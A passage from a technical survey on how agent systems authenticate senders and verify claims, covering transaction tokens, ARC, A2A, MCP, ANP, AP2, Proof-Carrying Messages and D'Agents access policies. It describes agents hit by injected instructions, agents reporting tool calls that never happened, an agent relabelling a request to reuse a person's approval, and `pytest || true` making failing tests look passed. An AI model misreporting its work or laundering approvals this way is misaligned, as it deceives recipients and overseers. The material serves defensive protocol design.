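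Inside a single organisation, a recipient may not need the path at all. It may be enough to know that nobody along the way has changed who asked for what. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe a token for this purpose:

1. A request reaches the edge of the trust domain, usually with an ordinary OAuth token.
2. The program that receives it sends the token and details of the request to a transaction token service. Each trust domain has exactly one.
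3. The service signs a new token containing the user's identity, the purpose of the request and any parameters that must stay the same.
4. Each program that works on the request checks this token and passes it on.

Suppose the managing director asks to pay £200 to a certain account, and an intruder controls one of the programs between the edge and the payment system. The intruder can change the account number in the request but not in the signed token. If the payment program compares the two numbers, it will refuse the payment. A D'Agents machine that sent a message for a visiting agent could have changed the message without creating such a mismatch.

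The token lasts minutes at most, which limits what an intruder can do with a stolen copy. Tulshibagwale and colleagues stress that it is not an authentication credential, so the payment program still needs something like mutual TLS to identify the program calling it.

Far fewer components can vouch falsely for Alice under this design. The token service can, and so can any program it allows to request tokens on a user's behalf, such as one that runs scheduled tasks. If five of the fifty components can do this, the illustrative 1% rate gives 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, compared with 39.5% when every machine can vouch for everyone.

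The token is less suited to agents built on language models, which often decide the parameters themselves. If the director tells an agent to settle this month's travel bills, the token can protect the director's name and the general purpose, but not the amounts, which the agent works out later. Tulshibagwale and colleagues want the purpose to be as narrow as possible, which is difficult when the agent's job is to find out what needs doing.

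The OAuth working group has reached consensus on the draft and planned to submit it for final review in December 2026. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a way to use the tokens with agents without adding new token types, but it is an individual's draft that the group has not adopted.

### Vouching between strangers

A transaction token is useful because everyone in the trust domain trusts the service that signed it. Email is the best test so far of whether parties that share no such service can rely on one another's authentication results instead.

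Forwarded email often fails the receiving server's checks even when it is genuine. SPF fails because the forwarder's server isn't on the author's published list. Mailing lists add footers or change subject lines, which invalidates the DKIM signature. DMARC then has no verified domain to match with the From line, so the email looks forged.

*The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (Andersen, Long and colleagues, 2019) proposes an experimental solution for email. Each server that handles a message records the results of its own checks, adds them to the message and signs the addition. The final recipient can see which servers handled the message and what each of them found. This record serves roughly the same purpose as the flag in D'Agents, except that every step is signed and remains visible.

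A message can be forged even if all its signatures are valid. For example, Mallory could register relay.example and write an email that appears to come from a firm's managing director. Mallory then adds a record stating that the email passed every check when it reached relay.example, and signs the record with that domain's key. The firm's server can confirm that the record came from relay.example, but the signature doesn't show whether the domain's operator told the truth.

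Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, report that the ARC experiment failed when messages passed between organisations that didn't know each other. Each recipient needed a reputation system to decide which handlers to believe, and in ten years nobody managed to build one that worked across the internet. Even the early adopters fell back on fixed lists of accepted handlers, and attackers had a reason to get onto those lists or to send their mail through a careless handler already on one. ARC did work inside single organisations, where operators used it to check that their own servers hadn't altered messages unexpectedly.

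ARC also recorded that a handler had changed a message but not what the change was, so a recipient couldn't tell an added footer from a new bank account number.

Adams and Levine argue for a decision and give no measurements, so theirs isn't a neutral evaluation. But their main point follows from ARC's design, which left every decision about trust to the recipient. They first called for an end to the experiment in a personal draft, *Concluding the ARC Experiment* (2025). The DMARC working group took up the draft in April 2026, and the change needs approval from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Adams and Levine want the useful parts of ARC to go into DKIM2, a planned successor to DKIM that would sign each message's source and destination.

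If the recipient's organisation has a reason to trust the intermediary that forwarded a message, the security vector can list the owner's status as "verified", with the intermediary's name in the verifier field. Otherwise, the status should be "claimed but unchecked", however many valid signatures the chain contains. The intermediary itself may still be "verified" as the sending system.

### Current work on agents

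*Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (August 2026 draft) points out that when an agent in one organisation uses a tool in another, the two organisations usually have no prior agreement about it. Unless the recipient can verify the owner's authority for itself, it is in the same position as an email server reading an ARC record from an unfamiliar domain.

Several drafts try to make the path verifiable. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors, and they propose six sets of rules in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The sets differ partly in whether the recipient sees the whole chain, a selection of it, or only the current actor. An April version, *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), lists agents that use MCP and A2A among the intended uses. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*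 (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that different kinds of token have no consistent way to name an actor.

None of these is a standard. The OAuth working group held online meetings in September 2026 on whether its old assumptions still hold for agents, and scheduled more for October. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that the group hasn't necessarily accepted the proposals on its agenda.

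Separately, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposes work on auditing agents that act for users across several organisations. A related draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is meant to let an auditor reconstruct the whole chain from what the user wanted to what the agents did, including delegations that change along the way.

In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, Thomas Fossati was not convinced that this needed a new group because he saw a lot of overlap with existing work in OAuth and WIMSE. The IETF declined Kühlewind's first request for a session in July. A preliminary session took place in San Francisco in November, but the IETF agenda limited it to use cases, scope and a possible charter, and ruled out presentations of solutions. A full record of who delegated what to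 whom would also add to the privacy risks that Flanagan describes.

The August draft, *Cross-Org Agent Delegation*, recommends that each step in a chain should only be able to narrow the authority it passes on. At present, the organisation that issues the tokens often enforces this through its own policy, and an outsider can't check that it did. If the limits came with evidence that any recipient could verify before acting, an agent in the middle couldn't turn Alice's permission to read the sales records into permission to change them. The recipient could be sure of this without trusting that agent, although it would still have to trust Alice's organisation to say which key is hers.

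## What current agent protocols tell the recipient

Four current agent protocols are Agent2Agent (A2A), for requests between agents; the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for an agent's calls to tools; the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which also connects agents; and AP2, for purchases. None of them delivers a complete security vector. Each supplies some of the facts, often outside the message, and the operator has to collect them and pass them to the agent.

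### A2A

In A2A, the agent that makes a request is the client, and the agent that receives it is the server. According to A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, identity belongs to the underlying connection and not to A2A's own messages. The client puts its credentials in the HTTP headers and its request in the body. Following an example in Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, a request for a refund would look roughly like this, with some fields left out:

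```
POST /message:send
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer <token>

{"message": {"messageId": "msg-91",
             "parts": [{"text": "Refund $120 on order 81"}]}}
```

The server's software has to authenticate every request, using the header. If it then passes only the body to the agent, the agent gets a message number, some text and a role field. The role is "user" for anything the client sends, even if the client is another agent rather than a person.

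The credentials determine what an A2A server can learn about the sender. A2A allows API keys, OAuth tokens and mutual TLS, among others. A certificate may identify only the company that hosts the agent, while an OAuth token may identify both the owner and the client program. A2A doesn't require credentials that distinguish the owner from the program, and each server can have its own rules for granting access by user, role, project or organisation. A2A requires encryption in production, so a vector could leave out the encryption mark.

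A2A provides a way to sign only one document, the Agent Card, in which a server publishes its name, skills, address and authentication requirements. Signing the card is optional, but it protects the client. AG2's *card signing*, a documentation page for an agent framework, points out that anyone who can alter a card can redirect the client's calls to another host or remove an authentication requirement. The signature also stays with the card when a client stores it or a registry passes it on.

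A signed card doesn't identify the sender of a request, because it describes the server, which is the recipient. Even if the client has published its own card, the signature covers only the description in that card, not the client's messages. Mallory could download the genuine card and mention it in a forged request.

The A2A Protocol specification lets a client that is checking a card's signature fetch the public key from an address in the signature's header. If the client accepts any address there, an attacker who replaces the card can sign the new one and link to the matching key. The client therefore needs a list of trusted keys, or at least of trusted addresses to fetch them from.

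During a long task, the server can send updates to an address the client supplied. The client is then the recipient, and it has to check the server's credentials and confirm that it started the task.

A2A has little protection for resent or stored messages. A server may use the message ID to detect duplicates but doesn't have to. It also decides which messages to keep, and a stored message has no signature to check later. An operator can add signatures and a message store, but Qiu and colleagues note that the sending and receiving organisations then have to agree on how to link a verification key to the sender's domain.

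A2A also has a procedure for getting approval. If an agent needs a person's permission for a destructive action, it can set its task to the "auth required" state and leave the client to obtain the permission. A client working for another agent can pass the request up the chain. The agent should normally receive the resulting credential over a separate secure channel. A2A doesn't define what this credential looks like, so the implementer has to decide what counts as proof that a person agreed.

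### MCP

In the July 2026 revision of MCP, a request can include a field called clientInfo, which contains the name and version of the client program. This field doesn't establish the sender's identity, because the client fills it in and nobody checks it. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) therefore limits it to display, logging and debugging, and advises against using it for security decisions. Servers describe themselves in a similar field, which is equally unreliable.

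Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and its rules apply only to connections over HTTP. Any verified identity comes from an OAuth token. A client that follows the rules sends a token with every request, usually on behalf of a user who approved the access. The token may limit that access, for example to reading files but not writing them.

An MCP server must check that a token was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. This covers the vector's "intended recipient" field only for the token, not the request that carries it. MCP uses bearer tokens, so a thief could attach one to a new request to the same server.

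The OAuth process separates the owner, who approves access, from the program, which requests it. But MCP leaves the design of the authorization server open, so the token that reaches the tool may not contain both names. The preferred identifier for a program is the address of a web page that describes it. All running copies of the program can share that address, so it can't identify a particular run.

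A client and server on the same machine can instead communicate through standard input and output. The server then takes its credentials from its environment, usually from settings supplied at launch. If an operator puts one shared account in those settings, the server can't distinguish between the agents that use it.

MCP is also stateless, so a server must not carry over a client's identity from an earlier request, even on the same connection, which may carry unrelated requests from several tasks. The verifier therefore has to fill in a new vector for each request. D'Agents, by contrast, could check an agent once, at registration, and then rely on its local channel.

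### ANP and AP2

According to *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), ANP signs ordinary requests using HTTP Message Signatures and a key that belongs to the sender's decentralised identifier, a name that leads to its holder's public keys. It also uses a time limit and a list of nonces to stop replays. The verifier can therefore fill in the sender's identifier and mark it as verified. Linking the identifier to an owner requires further evidence, and ANP's specification states that authentication alone does not imply business authority.

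AP2 uses "mandates", which are signed credentials that record who authorised a purchase, within what limits and until when. Each mandate works only with a particular agent's key, so AP2 distinguishes the person from the agent. AP2 also comes closest to the vector's "limits set by the owner". For example, a travel company could check that the managing director allowed the assistant to spend up to £500. But mandates cover only purchases, and Ghosh notes that version 0.2 doesn't provide a way for one agent to delegate to another.

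| Protocol | Source of the sender's identity | Are owner and agent separate? | What has a signature? | What must the implementer add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | Credentials in the HTTP headers | Only if the credentials separate them | The server's Agent Card, optionally; not the messages | A record that takes the sender's identity to the agent; signatures on messages that the recipient stores |
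| MCP, July 2026 | An OAuth token over HTTP, if the server requires one; settings on the machine for local connections | During authorization, but not always in the token | Often the token; not the request | Mandatory authorization; a record of the owner and program; separate local credentials for each agent |
| ANP | A signature with the key of the sender's identifier | Not by the signature alone | Each request | A link from the identifier to an owner; access rules |
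| AP2 0.2 | A mandate, and proof that the sender holds the agent's key | Yes | The mandate | Authentication for everything except purchases; delegation between agents |

Neither A2A nor MCP supplies a verified identifier for the running agent. A2A's task and context numbers identify pieces of work. *A2ABreak*, a security analysis that Ghosh summarises, found 11 vulnerabilities in A2A. One lets an attacker insert material into a conversation through its unprotected context number. Another is that identity is lost when agents delegate through several steps.

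### An authentic message can be false

Suppose an operator has filled all these gaps. A shop's customer-service agent asks its payments agent to refund $120 on order 81, and the payments agent gets a vector in which every check has succeeded. The message also contains three claims:

- Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order.
- The tests of the refund software passed.
- The customer-service agent fetched the order from the shop's own system.

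The vector shows that the customer-service agent made these claims, but not that they are true. A signature wouldn't show that either, because a mistaken or dishonest agent can sign a false statement.

Ghosh, who gives this example, argues that the problem is worse for agents built on language models than for conventional software. Injected instructions may have steered the agent. Language models also sometimes report the results of tool calls that never happened, so an agent can make a false claim even if nobody has attacked it. If the payments agent accepts and repeats the claim, other agents may rely on it.

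The payments agent could ask Alice and rerun the tests, but then there would be little point in having another agent do this work. To avoid repeating the work, the payments agent needs a record of what happened from someone other than the sender.

### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM) (Ghosh, October 2026) is a protocol for attaching such records to a message. It depends on a *signer*, a service that the agent can contact but not control. The signer holds the keys instead of the agent, and might run under a different account or on a different machine.

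1. Before the agent uses a tool, it asks the signer, which can allow the call, refuse it or ask a person.
2. If the result matters, a separate program called an executor makes the call and reports the result to the signer.
3. The signer adds the decision, any approval and the result to a log. Nobody can change or remove earlier records without detection, and the agent can't write to the log at all.
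4. When the agent composes a message, it chooses the records that support its claims. The signer supplies each one with an inclusion proof, which shows that the record is in the log.
5. The signer adds the time and a nonce, and signs the whole message. It signs only in the name of the agent that asked.
6. The recipient's verifier checks the signature, the proofs and the records, using a copy of the signer's public key that it already has. It doesn't need to contact anyone.

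The inclusion proof lets the agent disclose a few records without sending the whole log. The signer hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, is left. It signs the root and the number of records. A change to any record would change the root.

To prove that record C is in a log of four records, A, B, C and D, the agent sends C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, combines that with the hash for A and B, and compares the outcome with the signed root. The proof needs two hashes for four records and 20 for a million, because each extra hash doubles the number of records a proof can cover.

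A record can be genuine and still not support the claim, so PCM also has rules for matching them. It covers only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved a call, that the agent reached a certain host, and that it wrote a certain file. Each claim gets one of three results:

- *Proven*: the evidence is genuine, and a record from someone other than the agent supports the claim.
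- *Unproven*: there is no evidence, or only the agent's own report, or the verifier can't be certain that a record matches.
- *Failed*: the claim is malformed, the evidence is not genuine, or the records don't support the claim.

If the agent runs the tests itself and reports that they passed, the signer logs this as the agent's own report, which can never prove a claim. The signer labels each result according to the connection it arrived on, so the agent can't present its report as an executor's. D'Agents applied the same principle by having the server, not the sender, write the security vector.

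The verifier rejects the message if any claim fails. If no claim fails but one is unproven, the recipient should treat that claim as the sender's unverified statement and give it no extra trust, as with an unchecked identity.

The three results resemble the three statuses for a sender's identity, but a security vector should keep the two in separate fields because a verified sender can make a claim that fails.

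### The refund request

In Ghosh's worked example, Alice approves a grant, a signed permission with limits. It allows the customer-service agent to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour, but the agent may not pass this permission on. The agent then requests a $120 refund, and its message includes the grant and the claim that Alice approved it.

The evidence is three of the nine records in the log at that point. They record the signer's decision to ask a person about the grant, the question it asked, and Alice's answer. Each has a proof of four hashes. The verifier confirms that the three records belong together, that the signer issued this grant because of this approval, and that the order and amount are within its limits. It then accepts the message.

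Alice's answer alone would not be enough, because agents choose the names of their own calls. An agent could name a file-read request "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and cite her approval as permission for a refund. An early draft of PCM would have allowed this. With all three records, the verifier can see what she was asked to approve.

Ghosh's demonstration also shows how small changes affect the outcome:

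| What the agent does | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Requests $120 with the grant and the approval records | Accepted |
| Adds a claim that the refund tests passed, without evidence | Accepted, with that claim unproven |
| Changes the hash of one approval record | Rejected |
| Requests $500 | Rejected, because the grant's limit is $200 |
| Asks the signer to sign as a different agent | The signer refuses |

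To prove the claim about the tests, the agent would have to get an executor to run them. The log would then show only that a particular command finished without an error, which doesn't prove that the tests passed. For example, `pytest || true` reports success even when the tests fail. PCM therefore accepts only a single plain command that begins in one of 42 listed ways. Some permitted commands can still be made to run no tests and finish without an error, so the recipient needs its own list of the exact test commands it will accept.

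### The benchmark

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, of which 712 were false. The messages came from real test runs, web requests, file changes and approvals, and Ghosh labelled each one by what had happened rather than by what a verifier concluded. The false ones fell into 16 classes, including invented events, failures reported as successes, altered records, replays and expired grants.

For comparison, Ghosh modeled what six deployed protocols let a recipient check. The models follow the protocols' specifications and don't run their software.

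| What the recipient uses | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| PCM | 10 |
| AP2 mandates | 504 |
| Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's system of purchase mandates | 509 |
| SCITT, which proves that a signed statement is in a log | 550 |
| HTTP Message Signatures with replay checks, as in ANP | 682 |
| uAgents, whose senders sign each message | 702 |
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | 712 |
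| Plain A2A | 712 |

These results don't rank the protocols fairly. Ghosh designed both PCM and the benchmark, and most of the other protocols were never meant to check such claims. Of the false messages, 450 concern tests, hosts or files, which a purchase mandate doesn't cover. AP2 did well on its own subject, accepting only 21 of the 90 messages that misused a grant or other authority. But its total of 504 accepted messages is too low, because the model rejected some false approvals only for lacking details it needed. Ghosh's best estimate of a faithful count is 553.

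A recipient using AP2, SCITT and HTTP Message Signatures together still accepted 365 false messages. The combination provides signatures, replay protection and a log, but it doesn't require a claim to match a record from someone other than the sender. An agent could cite a genuine record unrelated to its claim.

All 10 of PCM's errors involved stale evidence. In five, the tests passed, somebody changed the code, the tests failed, and the agent cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent wrote a file twice and cited the first version. The records were genuine, but a PCM claim means only that an event happened, not that its result still holds.

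A recipient can reduce this risk by refusing evidence that is old or predates the last code change. If it has the file, it can compute the hash itself. Ghosh also plans to have messages include every record since the claimed event, so an agent can't leave out a later failure.

PCM rejected 626 of the other false messages and marked 76 as unproven. Those 76 are harmless only if the recipient doesn't act on them.

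Ghosh set four targets before the first run, and PCM met two of them. It never treated an agent's own report as proof, and two separately written verifiers agreed on every message. PCM missed the target of accepting no false messages. It also missed the target of proving at least 99% of the honest claims that had proper evidence, because it proved only 76 of 78, or 97.4%. In the two unproven cases, the agent had reached a web server, which replied that the page did not exist. The log recorded an error, so PCM rejected both honest messages.

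The figure of 10 also comes from a second round of testing. In the first, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages, and 13 of those did not involve stale evidence. Six used Alice's approval of one request to support another, such as a $5 approval for a $50 refund. Seven exploited an ambiguous way of writing internet addresses. Ghosh corrected both faults, added some messages and ran the benchmark again. That is a sensible way to improve a protocol, but it means the final score mostly covers tricks PCM's designer already knew about. A better test would use false messages written by someone else.

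Checking a message took about a millisecond (0.8 ms for one verifier and 1.2 ms for the other). A typical message with one claim was 4 to 6 kilobytes, or 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof. The sender may have to wait about a second after a tool call before the signer can supply evidence of the call.

### Trusting the signer

Running the system is the greater burden, because an operator has to maintain the signer, route tool calls through it and provide executors for the important ones. Anything the agent does by other means is still supported only by the agent's own report. An executor can also cause false proofs by mislabelling its work. If it logged a successful web request under the name of a command-line tool, PCM could accept the log entry as proof that the tests had passed.

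Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, grants and log records, because PCM uses the same key for all of them. Outside witnesses can countersign the log, which makes a false history easier to detect, but they don't countersign messages or grants. PCM can't cancel a grant early, so grants that people issue expire within 24 hours.

Within one firm, this may be a good tradeoff. The firm's security staff can run the signer where no agent can reach it, and they have one small service to protect instead of every agent. Between firms, the sender's side would normally run the signer. A fraudster could set up both an agent and a signer, log an approval by a person who doesn't exist, and attach a valid proof. The recipient therefore has to decide whose signers to trust, and nobody has solved that problem for email between strangers.

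*Notarized Agents*, another proposal that Ghosh discusses, requires a service to sign a receipt when an agent calls it. If a stranger claimed to have paid a bank, a receipt from the bank would be more convincing than a record from the stranger's own signer. But every service would have to issue receipts, whereas PCM needs nothing from the services.

Neither approach would be enough for the firm whose supplier has supposedly changed banks. PCM could prove that the managing director approved a payment to the new account, but if a fraudulent email had misled the director too, the money would still go to the fraudster. To find out whose account it is, somebody has to call the supplier on a number the firm already had.

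## Deciding what the sender may do

A recipient that has a security vector still has to decide whether to grant the request. The sample search engine by Gray and colleagues decides using the three tests mentioned earlier, and a small change to any of them could make it grant a request from the wrong sender.

### The search engine in D'Agents

The search engine first turns on signatures for its messages and registers with the server under the name "search-engine". A D'Agents server can reserve such names for particular owners, so Mallory's agent can't take the name and collect other people's queries. The search engine then requests a long lifetime and permission to read the documents and their index. It gets these only if its owner, such as the machine's administrator, is entitled to them.

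After that, it repeats a few steps, which look like this in simplified form:

```
repeat:
    wait for a query and its security vector
    if "same machine" is not yes:         return an error; start again
    if "owner authenticated" is not yes:  return an error; start again
    if the owner is not on the list:      return an error; start again
    answer the query
```

The same-machine test rejects every remote agent, even when there is strong evidence of its owner's identity. Agents must travel to this search engine's machine to use it, which makes sense if a search takes many small steps. Gray and colleagues note that a search engine with more powerful commands might omit this test and accept remote queries.

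Programmers have to be careful about which messages they count as local. If a relay program on the machine receives messages from the internet and passes them on, the messages appear to come from the machine itself. According to its *Secure Channel* documentation page, Osaurus, which connects phones to agents on a computer, treats relayed messages as remote even though they arrive over loopback, the connection a machine uses to reach itself.

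The agent looks up the owner's name only after checking its status. All three tests have to succeed, so in principle their order makes no difference. The danger is that a program will do something with the name before checking its status. Suppose the search engine looked up the name first:

- If it returned a special error for names that aren't on the list, Mallory could send unsigned queries under many names and learn who has access.
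- If it counted each query towards the owner's daily limit, Mallory could use up Alice's.
- If a programmer later added a shortcut that answered the administrator's queries immediately, Mallory would only have to give the administrator's name.

The published code returns the same error in all three cases, so a refused sender doesn't learn which test it failed.

Some software has omitted the status check. *Local Security Model*, the documentation for a program that carries messages between agents on one machine, reports that versions before 0.9.0 accepted whatever name the caller gave. Any script running under the user's account could give the coordinating agent's name and delete that agent's entire message history.

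### What the resource managers allowed

For files, the screen and other built-in resources, D'Agents left the decision to six resource managers. Each was an agent with a configuration file of owners and their rights. A manager also considered whether the server had authenticated the owner and whether the requesting agent was on the same machine. The default policies were simple:

| Requesting agent | Default rights |
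|---|---|
| On the machine, with an authenticated and authorized owner | Whatever the file lists for that owner |
| On the machine, but anonymous | Mainly reading certain libraries and start-up files |
| On another machine | None |

The managers differed in how finely they could divide access. The file manager could let an agent read one file and write another, up to a maximum size. The screen and network managers could only grant all access or none, so their policies tended to exclude visiting agents. The developers worried, for instance, that a visiting agent might cover the whole screen with one window. For processor time and similar resources, each agent began with a small allowance and had to ask for more.

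A manager made the decision, and a separate module in the language interpreter carried it out. An administrator could therefore change the policy by replacing a manager, without altering the Tcl, Java or Scheme software. An agent could also write to a manager directly, but the manager's approval had no effect unless it came through the interpreter's module.

### A policy for a records database

The search engine treats all documents and all permitted owners alike. An agent that guards a firm's sales records needs finer rules. Suppose the database contains a public price list, ordinary sales records and confidential customer contracts. The access list allows Alice to read the records and contracts, and Bob to read and change them. The agent applies these rules in order:

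1. If any of the six facts is missing, unreadable or inconsistent with the others, treat the sender as a stranger.
2. Let anyone, including a stranger, read the price list. Refuse strangers everything else.
3. Refuse unless the server authenticated the owner.
4. If the sender is on another machine, refuse unless the server authenticated that machine. Also refuse if the machine is on a list of compromised ones.
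5. Refuse unless the access list allows this owner to do this to this record.
6. If the record is confidential and the sender is on another machine, answer only over an encrypted channel.

Rule 4 requires the machine to be authenticated because an intruder on a blocked machine could otherwise give a different machine's name. Blocking is still a weak defence by itself. As Lampson and colleagues point out, one principal may have several names or keys, so it is hard to be sure of excluding that principal. The rule can also make an agent refuse a genuine request in D'Agents, where a message from the agent's home machine has only the owner's signature. This happens if the server can't authenticate the machine some other way, such as with mutual TLS.

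Four messages show how the rules work:

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Read the March sales | Correct a March figure | Read the March sales | Read a confidential contract |
| Owner | Alice | Bob | Alice | Alice |
| Owner authenticated? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sending machine | Records | Lab 2 | Lab 2 | Lab 2 |
| Machine authenticated? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
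| Encrypted? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same machine? | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Outcome** | **Answer** | **Make the change** | **Refuse** | **Answer only over an encrypted channel** |

Message 1 is local and verified. It isn't encrypted, but it never crossed a network. The access list allows Alice to read the March sales.

Message 2 is remote and verified. The search engine in D'Agents would have refused it for being remote, but under this policy the agent accepts it because the server authenticated both Bob and Lab 2. If Alice had sent the same request, the agent would have refused it because she may only read the records.

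In message 3, the sender claims to be Alice's agent, but the server couldn't confirm it. The machine's authentication and the encryption don't help identify the sender, since anyone with an account on Lab 2 could have sent the message. The receiving agent can suggest that the sender sign the message and try again.

Message 4 is verified but unencrypted. Alice is allowed to read the contract, and her signature shows that nobody altered the request on the way. An eavesdropper may have learned which contract she wants, but the agent can still protect the contract by encrypting its reply. In D'Agents, it could turn on encryption, and the system would use Lab 2's public key. The agent shouldn't use a key that came unsigned with the request, because Mallory could have substituted her own. If it can't encrypt the reply, it should ask Alice's agent to connect again over an encrypted channel.

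### Testing every combination

Four of the six facts are yes-or-no marks, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A programmer can check all of them for each kind of request. If Alice asks to read a confidential contract, the results should be:

| Sender's location and machine | Owner yes, encrypted yes | Owner yes, encrypted no | Owner no, encrypted yes | Owner no, encrypted no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
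| Remote, machine authenticated | Answer | Answer only over an encrypted channel | Refuse | Refuse |
| Remote, machine not authenticated | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Same machine, authenticated | Cannot occur | Answer | Cannot occur | Refuse |
| Same machine, not authenticated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | Cannot occur |

Six combinations can't occur if the server works properly. Four of these say that the sender is on the server's own machine but that the server couldn't authenticate the machine. The other two describe an encrypted local message. (This assumes that the server never encrypts local messages. Gray and colleagues say only that it doesn't need to.)

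The programmer should test these six as well, because a faulty server might produce them. If a relay makes a message from the internet look local, the message could well arrive marked as both local and encrypted. Under Rule 1, the agent treats the sender as a stranger, and it should also alert somebody.

With three kinds of record, two operations (reading and changing) and three owners (Alice, Bob and someone not on the list), the full set of tests has 16 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 288 cases. A program can run them all in well under a second.

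#### Missing fields

If each mark can also be missing, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and 65 of them have at least one missing mark. Rule 1 gives all 65 the same result, so they are easy to test.

The agent has to treat a missing field as a failure because an attacker may be able to remove the field, for example by sending a malformed message that makes the verifier stop halfway. Fields can also go missing by accident, such as when a programmer updates the verifier but not the agent.

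In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), an early survey of the subject, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. A fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to make it refuse legitimate requests, and somebody soon complains, whereas a fault in one that excludes people tends to let them in, and nobody may notice.

The D'Agents code follows this advice. It refuses a sender unless a mark has the one acceptable value. In Tcl, reading a nonexistent list position returns an empty string, so the agent refuses in that case too. If the code refused only senders marked "not authenticated", it would accept the empty string.

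In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) reports making this kind of mistake in an early version of ScopeGate, a program that checks the payments and other actions that an agent proposes. ScopeGate checked whether a payment was greater than the limit. This let through NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because computers never treat NaN as greater than another value. ScopeGate now requires an ordinary number between zero and the limit, and refuses the action if an error occurs during the check.

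### Remembered decisions and revocation

Asking a resource manager for permission before reading each character of a file would have been far too slow. The interpreter's module in D'Agents therefore stored each answer in a list. If an agent tried to run the program `ls`, the module checked the list first and contacted the manager only if it found neither a "yes" nor a "no".

The managers also answered requests as broadly as they could. An agent that asked for one file but was entitled to the whole file system got permission for the whole file system. This avoided later requests, but it meant that an out-of-date list could contain much more authority than the agent had asked for.

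When an administrator changed the policy, the modules of all running agents had to discard their saved answers. The Dartmouth group was building a tool to send the new policy to the managers and tell the modules to do this. The group had not yet worked out how to send that instruction efficiently.

It was harder to withdraw something an agent was already using. If the user wanted an agent to close some of its windows, the agent's code had to handle a window suddenly disappearing. Gray and colleagues thought it would be simpler to terminate the agent or send it home. Saltzer and Schroeder had described the same dilemma with sensitive files in 1975. Letting someone finish with a file may be unacceptable, but cutting them off immediately may badly disrupt their work.

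The search engine checks its access list for every query, so removing Alice from the list should block her next query. But the server authenticates a visiting agent when it arrives and then relies on the name it recorded. If Alice reports a stolen key an hour later, the server will still treat any agent the thief has already sent as an authenticated agent of Alice's until somebody removes that agent.

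#### How long a withdrawn permission lasts

Lampson and colleagues gave each remembered fact a limited lifetime, typically 30 minutes, so a program can keep honoring a withdrawn permission until its remembered copy expires. They decided against notifying every program that had remembered a fact, because this takes extra work and fails if a program is unreachable.

Suppose the database agent looks Alice up at 10:00, finds that she may read the sales records, and stores that answer for 30 minutes. If the administrator removes her from the list at 10:05, the database agent still answers her until 10:30. In those 25 minutes, her agent could copy 25 × 60 × 10 = 15,000 records at ten records a second. The longest delay is just under 30 minutes, and the average is about 15 if removals happen at random times and the database agent always has a stored answer.

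Delays in withdrawing access can also add up. Suppose a certificate that gives Alice access is valid from 10:00 to 10:30, and its issuer withdraws her access at 10:01. If the database agent checks the certificate at 10:29 and stores the result for 30 minutes, she has access until 10:59. Lampson and colleagues avoid this by making a conclusion expire as soon as any fact it depends on expires, so her access would end at 10:30.

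Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay but require more checks. Checking a certificate took 15 milliseconds on 1992 hardware. Checking two certificates for each of 50 senders every 30 minutes would have taken 1.5 seconds, or about 0.1% of the processor's time. A one-minute lifetime would have raised that to 2.5%, which might have been acceptable to protect confidential records.

More seriously, the source of the permission has to be available whenever a copy expires, and keeping a service online all the time also makes it easier to attack. Lampson and colleagues suggest having a well-protected authority, normally offline, sign a long-lived certificate, which an online service countersigns for short periods. The certificate works only with both signatures, so an intruder who takes over the online service can delay the withdrawal of a permission but can't grant anyone new access.

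For the sales database, a sensible compromise would be to remember for a few minutes that a sender may read ordinary records, but to check the list again before making any change or giving a confidential answer.

### The confused deputy

Some researchers argue that an agent should not decide what to allow on the basis of who is asking, because a program can identify everyone correctly and still misuse its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the best-known example, which took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

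A compiler at Tymshare let users name a file for debugging output. It also recorded in a file called STAT which language features people used. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in the compiler's own directory so that it could update STAT.

The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One user gave BILL as the name of the debugging file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler replaced the billing records with debugging output.

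Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the company and the user, but the operating system gave it no way to specify which one it was using. It was supposed to use the company's authority to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging file.

The obvious fixes don't work well. Stopping the compiler from writing debugging output to its own directory would have blocked users who had legitimate access to files there. Rejecting the name BILL would have left other sensitive files unprotected. Hardy's colleagues added a command that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two, and there were kinds of authority other than file access.

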